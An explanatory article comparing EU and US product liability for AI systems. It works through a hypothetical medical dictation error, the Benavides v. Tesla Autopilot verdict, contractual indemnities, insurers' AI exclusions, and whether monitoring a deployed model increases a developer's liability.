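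The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software as well as in the rest of the product. A company that gives away a model's weights while selling a hosted version, as OpenAI did with Whisper, could have trouble showing that the free release had nothing to do with its business.

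Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, including death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The hospital can't use the directive to recover what it spent correcting its records.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the instructions, the design and any reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The example in the recitals is a machine operator who loses concentration. According to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer can't protect itself by listing every conceivable error in its manual. A clear limit on use still affects what people can expect of the product.

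### Liability that continues after the sale

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, if the manufacturer controls that cause. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. A developer therefore controls a hosted model for as long as the service runs, and a delivered copy for as long as the developer can update it.

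Suppose a hospital starts using the speech-to-text product in 2027, and a 2029 update makes the model confuse two drug names. The developer is responsible for that defect, and it can't defend itself by citing only what science knew in 2027. The directive excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available, but when the product is still under the manufacturer's control, that test covers the whole period of control.

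According to its recitals, the directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. But a manufacturer can be liable for an injury that a safety update would have prevented, unless it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires security updates, as Prighter's *Recital 31* sets out. That act doesn't apply to products under the EU's medical device regulations, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*.

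### Several companies, one patient

The integrator that sells the note-taking product is liable for the whole product, including the developer's model. The developer is liable too if a defect in its model made the product defective. The patient can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies settle how to split it. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable as well.

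The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the integrator's design or instructions, such as a system prompt instructing the model to round doses to the nearest ten. This defence would not apply if the model had misrecognised the spoken dose.

The hospital's mistakes don't reduce what the companies owe the patient. Under Article 13, liability stays the same when a third party contributed to the damage, and only the injured person's own fault can lower it. Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude liability towards the injured person. An acceptable use policy may help a developer show how it presented the product, or recover money from the hospital afterwards, but it can't stop the patient's claim.

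### Proving the claim

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would often be impossible without the companies' records, so the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible. The company may have to compile documents that don't yet exist, such as a summary of its test results. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

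The court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, including a rule requiring it to keep logs.
- The product malfunctioned obviously in foreseeable or ordinary use.

Another presumption matters most for AI, and it applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even why explaining it would be hard. The company needs evidence to rebut any of these presumptions.

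Patients generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

### Where national law stands

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late in passing them. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three of the 27 member states had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament held its first debate on a bill in March and planned for the law to start on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026).

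Delay in passing a national law to implement a directive matters because a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Without the new law, courts would have to interpret the old one to fit the directive as far as the old law's wording allows, and the patient might have to claim any remaining compensation from the state.

National laws will also differ slightly. Finland will not let companies argue that a defect could not have been discovered, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals make it easier for claimants to show that their case is too difficult to prove, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

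### The American rules

American product liability is mostly state law. A patient can usually sue for negligence, for a defective design or for a failure to warn. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design, which are typical. A manufacturer doesn't have to make a product that nobody can misuse, but under the first test the design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe.

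The component-parts doctrine also affects medical AI. It makes a supplier liable if its component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product whose design caused harm. Similar reasoning helped DuPont win its cases over jaw implants. A developer that sells an integrator a general-purpose speech model without defects is fairly safe under this rule, but less so if its engineers spent a month helping the integrator set up drug ordering.

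The learned-intermediary doctrine lets makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor decides on the treatment. It fits an alarm that only doctors see but is poorly suited to a consumer chatbot, where there is no doctor to pass the warning on. Courts have yet to decide how far it covers general-purpose software in a hospital.

Federal law also blocks some claims. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's full premarket approval, unless the state rule matches a federal one. In 1996 it had refused similar protection to a device cleared through the quicker route, which requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. Most AI devices take the quicker route, so few developers get this protection, and developers of products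 the FDA has never reviewed don't get it at all.

### Is AI software a product in American law?

Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts have traditionally thought of products as physical things. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. But in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida treated a companion chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The case concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using the app. The judge also let a claim go forward against Google as a component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

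This distinction would probably help an injured patient. A claim that a dictation model transcribed a number incorrectly is about how the software works, whereas a claim that a chatbot gave bad advice is closer to a claim about speech.

Bills in Congress would assign liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor uses their model to serve a client, as long as they publish the model's specifications and known failures. This would encourage disclosure, but a patient could sue only the doctor or hospital, even when the model caused the error. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from escaping liability by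 arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance features on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

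Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, to highways and limited-access roads. McGee was on a two-lane country road with junctions and pedestrians, but the car still let him switch Autopilot on. Its sensors detected the stop sign, the parked car and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have used a location lock to block Autopilot on such roads. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, testified that other carmakers were already doing this (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies*, 2025). Federal crash investigators had recommended such a limit to Tesla and five other carmakers after an earlier fatal crash. Tesla replied that industry guidance for this level of automation left the choice of road to the driver.

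The plaintiffs' case was weaker on causation. Their own experts accepted that a location lock wouldn't have stopped McGee from speeding, and that other drivers ran the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued in response that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. He said he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury could accept this argument, since a defect only has to be a substantial cause of the injury, not the sole one.

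The judge also let the jury consider whether Tesla's warnings were adequate. She considered the messages on the car's screen closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not what might happen if they didn't. The manual described the danger clearly, but McGee hadn't read it, and Cummings testified that the electronic version was hard to reach. An AI developer has a similar problem if its limits appear on page 40 of its online terms.

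Tesla's system had also locked the driver, McGee, out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for inattention. He often regained access by stopping, putting the car in park and driving on. According to the court's order, Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla's bill was therefore:

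| Part of the award | Calculation | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | 33% of $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | 33% of $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | Against Tesla alone | $200.00 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. If he had been the plaintiff, he would have received nothing in most states because he was mostly to blame, as Marquette University Law School explains. An injured patient, like the bystanders, has usually done nothing wrong.

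Under the EU directive's rule on third parties, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. But European courts would probably have valued the injuries at far less, and the directive provides only for compensation, not punitive damages, so a company can be liable for a larger share of the harm in Europe and still pay much less.

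Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with the latest entry on 9 July.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which the business group filed with three other associations, argues that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding more. The groups warn that manufacturers will leave such features out if the law allows this. They say that location locks were not standard in 2019, and that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, another feature the plaintiffs wanted, could make a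 car brake for no reason and cause a crash behind it. Automatic braking does involve that trade-off, but the argument is much less persuasive for the location lock, which would have switched off a feature on roads where Tesla itself told people not to use it.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, finding the technology state of the art. Bloom distinguished that case because the record before her contained evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. According to Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the verdict or cut punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That cap would be $127.7 million if based on Tesla's own share of compensatory damages, reducing the total to about $170 million, but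 $387 million if based on the full $129 million, which would not reduce the award.

### One injury under both systems

Suppose a hospital subscribes to a hosted general-purpose model for writing letters. The terms of use forbid using it for drug orders. Doctors on a night ward start dictating orders anyway, and the model writes "fifty" when one of them says "fifteen". The doctor signs the order without reading it, and the patient suffers kidney damage that costs $2 million in care and lost income.

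The hospital is probably liable for negligence in both systems, because it used the model for a forbidden purpose and nobody checked the dose. The developer's liability depends much more on what it knew.

| | The developer did not know | The developer knew and did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Uncertain. If the court finds a defect, the developer owes up to the full $2 million | A finding of defect is more likely, and the amount is the same |
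| United States | The developer may well win, or bear a small share | A much larger share is likely, and punitive damages are possible |

If the developer didn't know about the medical use, its best argument in Europe is that nobody is entitled to expect a letter-writing tool to be safe for drug orders that nobody reads over. The patient would answer that doctors dictate all day, so somebody was bound to dictate a dose, and that the product could have highlighted numbers for checking. The developer's argument would be very hard to defend if its own advertisements showed medical use.

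In an American court, the developer could also argue that the hospital's breach of the terms was the real cause of the harm. A jury might assign the developer 10% of the blame. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would then owe $200,000 of the $2 million in damages. Some states would let the patient collect the full $2 million from the developer if the hospital couldn't pay.

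Now suppose the developer's monthly report had shown for half a year that this account was sending drug doses at night. Under the directive, the patient doesn't have to prove fault, or that the developer knew about the use. But the developer can no longer argue that the use was unforeseeable, and the patient can ask the court to order disclosure of the report. In the United States, the case begins to resemble Tesla's, because the developer had a record of misuse, could have blocked it and kept collecting the fees. If the jury raised the developer's share to 40%, the developer would owe $800,000 before any punitive damages.

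If the developer knew about the problem but had warned the hospital, blocked the orders its classifier could recognise and set a date for suspension, a jury would have much less reason to blame it for one order that got through. In Europe, the same steps would help to show that the product was as safe as people could expect, though they wouldn't guarantee it.

Ignorance isn't a complete defence to negligence either, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have known. A developer that saw recordings arriving from a hospital account at 3 a.m. and never asked about them may be treated much like one that knew.

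### Indemnities between vendors and hospitals

The patient's claim determines who pays first, and contracts between the companies and the hospital then shift the cost among them. If the hospital in the example promised to indemnify the developer for any use outside the terms, it would have to reimburse the developer's $800,000 as well as pay its own $1.2 million. It would probably object that the developer knew about the drug orders and accepted them by continuing to take the hospital's money. In some places, the law also won't enforce an indemnity for the developer's own gross negligence.

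Vendors usually limit their own promises much more tightly. Many software contracts cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a contract, if the hospital pays $100,000 a year and the model's error causes a $2 million injury during a permitted use, the hospital could recover at most $100,000 from the vendor. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who can still sue the vendor directly if the law allows it.

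A fairer division of liability would follow what each side can control. The vendor would pay for injuries caused by the model's errors during the defined use, up to a limit that matches the possible harm. The hospital would pay for injuries caused by using the model outside the defined use or failing to check its output. Records of which version ran and who signed each note would settle most disputes about which side pays.

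Under the directive, an integrator may agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component caused the harm. Without such a waiver, a single claim could bankrupt a ten-person developer. The waiver doesn't affect the patient's claim, because the integrator remains liable for the whole product.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

An indemnity from a hospital is worth little if its insurer won't pay. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under one of them, a company's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for some professional and management policies. A hospital's malpractice insurance may still cover a doctor who failed to read an order, but the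 hospital needs to check the wording before it signs an indemnity. Reed Smith gives companies in Europe similar advice about the new directive.

Insurers have reason to be cautious, both because they lack data and because one fault can injure people everywhere at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a $2 million claim. It expects to pay $20 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will rarely pay more than $40 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and one fault affects all of them, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other. The average is still $20 million a year, but a $2 billion loss could ruin the insurer.

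Limiting this shared risk may therefore do more to restore insurance cover than lowering the error rate. An insurer could ask the developer to introduce updates at a few hospitals first, or to show that it can switch off one function within an hour. Both conditions require the developer to keep some control over the product after selling it.

### Does keeping control cost the developer more?

Some developers may conclude that they should hand over a copy, stop monitoring it and leave the hospital to deal with any harm, and the directive gives this argument some support. Suppose a developer delivers a dictation model in 2027 that correctly transcribes the name of every drug then on sale. In 2029 a new drug arrives, and the model writes down an older one with a similar name. If the developer can still update the copy, a court could hold it liable for failing to do so. If the developer gave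 up that ability in 2027, it can argue that the model had no defect when it left the developer's control.

But this helps only with faults that arise later. If the model already invented sentences during silences when it was sold, the developer is liable for that defect whether or not it kept control. Without control, the developer also can't repair the fault before more patients are harmed. A delivered copy doesn't change by itself, so most of its serious faults will have been there from the start.

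The directive also bases control on the ability to update the product, not on monitoring its use. A developer that hosts its model already has control in the legal sense, even if it chooses not to look at how people use the model. Under the recitals, updating the model doesn't prove that the old version was defective, and American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of an earlier defect.

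Knowing about a fault is a greater worry for developers in the United States, where it can increase both their share of the damages and the punitive damages. Suppose a fault causes ten injuries a year, costing $500,000 each. Monitoring costs $300,000 a year and repairs cost $200,000, and together they reduce the injuries to two a year. Courts make the developer pay for 30% of the harm if it didn't know about the fault and 60% if it did.

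| What the developer does | Spending | Liability | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't monitor | $0 | 30% of $5 million | $1.5 million |
| Monitors and repairs | $500,000 | 60% of $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Monitors but doesn't repair | $300,000 | 60% of $5 million | $3.3 million |

With these figures, the law mainly punishes a developer that finds a fault and doesn't fix it. Not monitoring is cheapest only if the share a developer pays when it doesn't know about the fault falls below 22%, which could easily happen if patients rarely learn that software caused their injury. The claim that liability discourages monitoring is therefore most plausible where injuries are hard to trace. Strict liability weakens the effect, because a developer that must pay for a defect either way saves nothing by not knowing about it.

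The EU's rules on evidence also give developers a reason to keep some records. A developer that deleted everything has nothing to disclose, but it also can't rebut a presumption that its model was defective. Monthly counts of checked notes and errors could show that the model was working normally on that ward and that the wrong dose probably came from somewhere else.

Tesla told the Florida court that the verdict would "chill innovation" and "harm road safety", according to Fortune (2025). Its actions since then are weak evidence for or against that claim. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a series of other pending cases and retired the Autopilot name. Tesla still sells driver assistance under a different name, for a much wider range of roads.

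A developer worried about open-ended liability in Europe can announce when support for a delivered version will end, give hospitals time to replace it, and then give up its ability to update the copies. This limits its responsibility for new faults, but not for faults that existed when the product was sold. Hospitals that still use the old version after support ends will have a product its developer can no longer repair.
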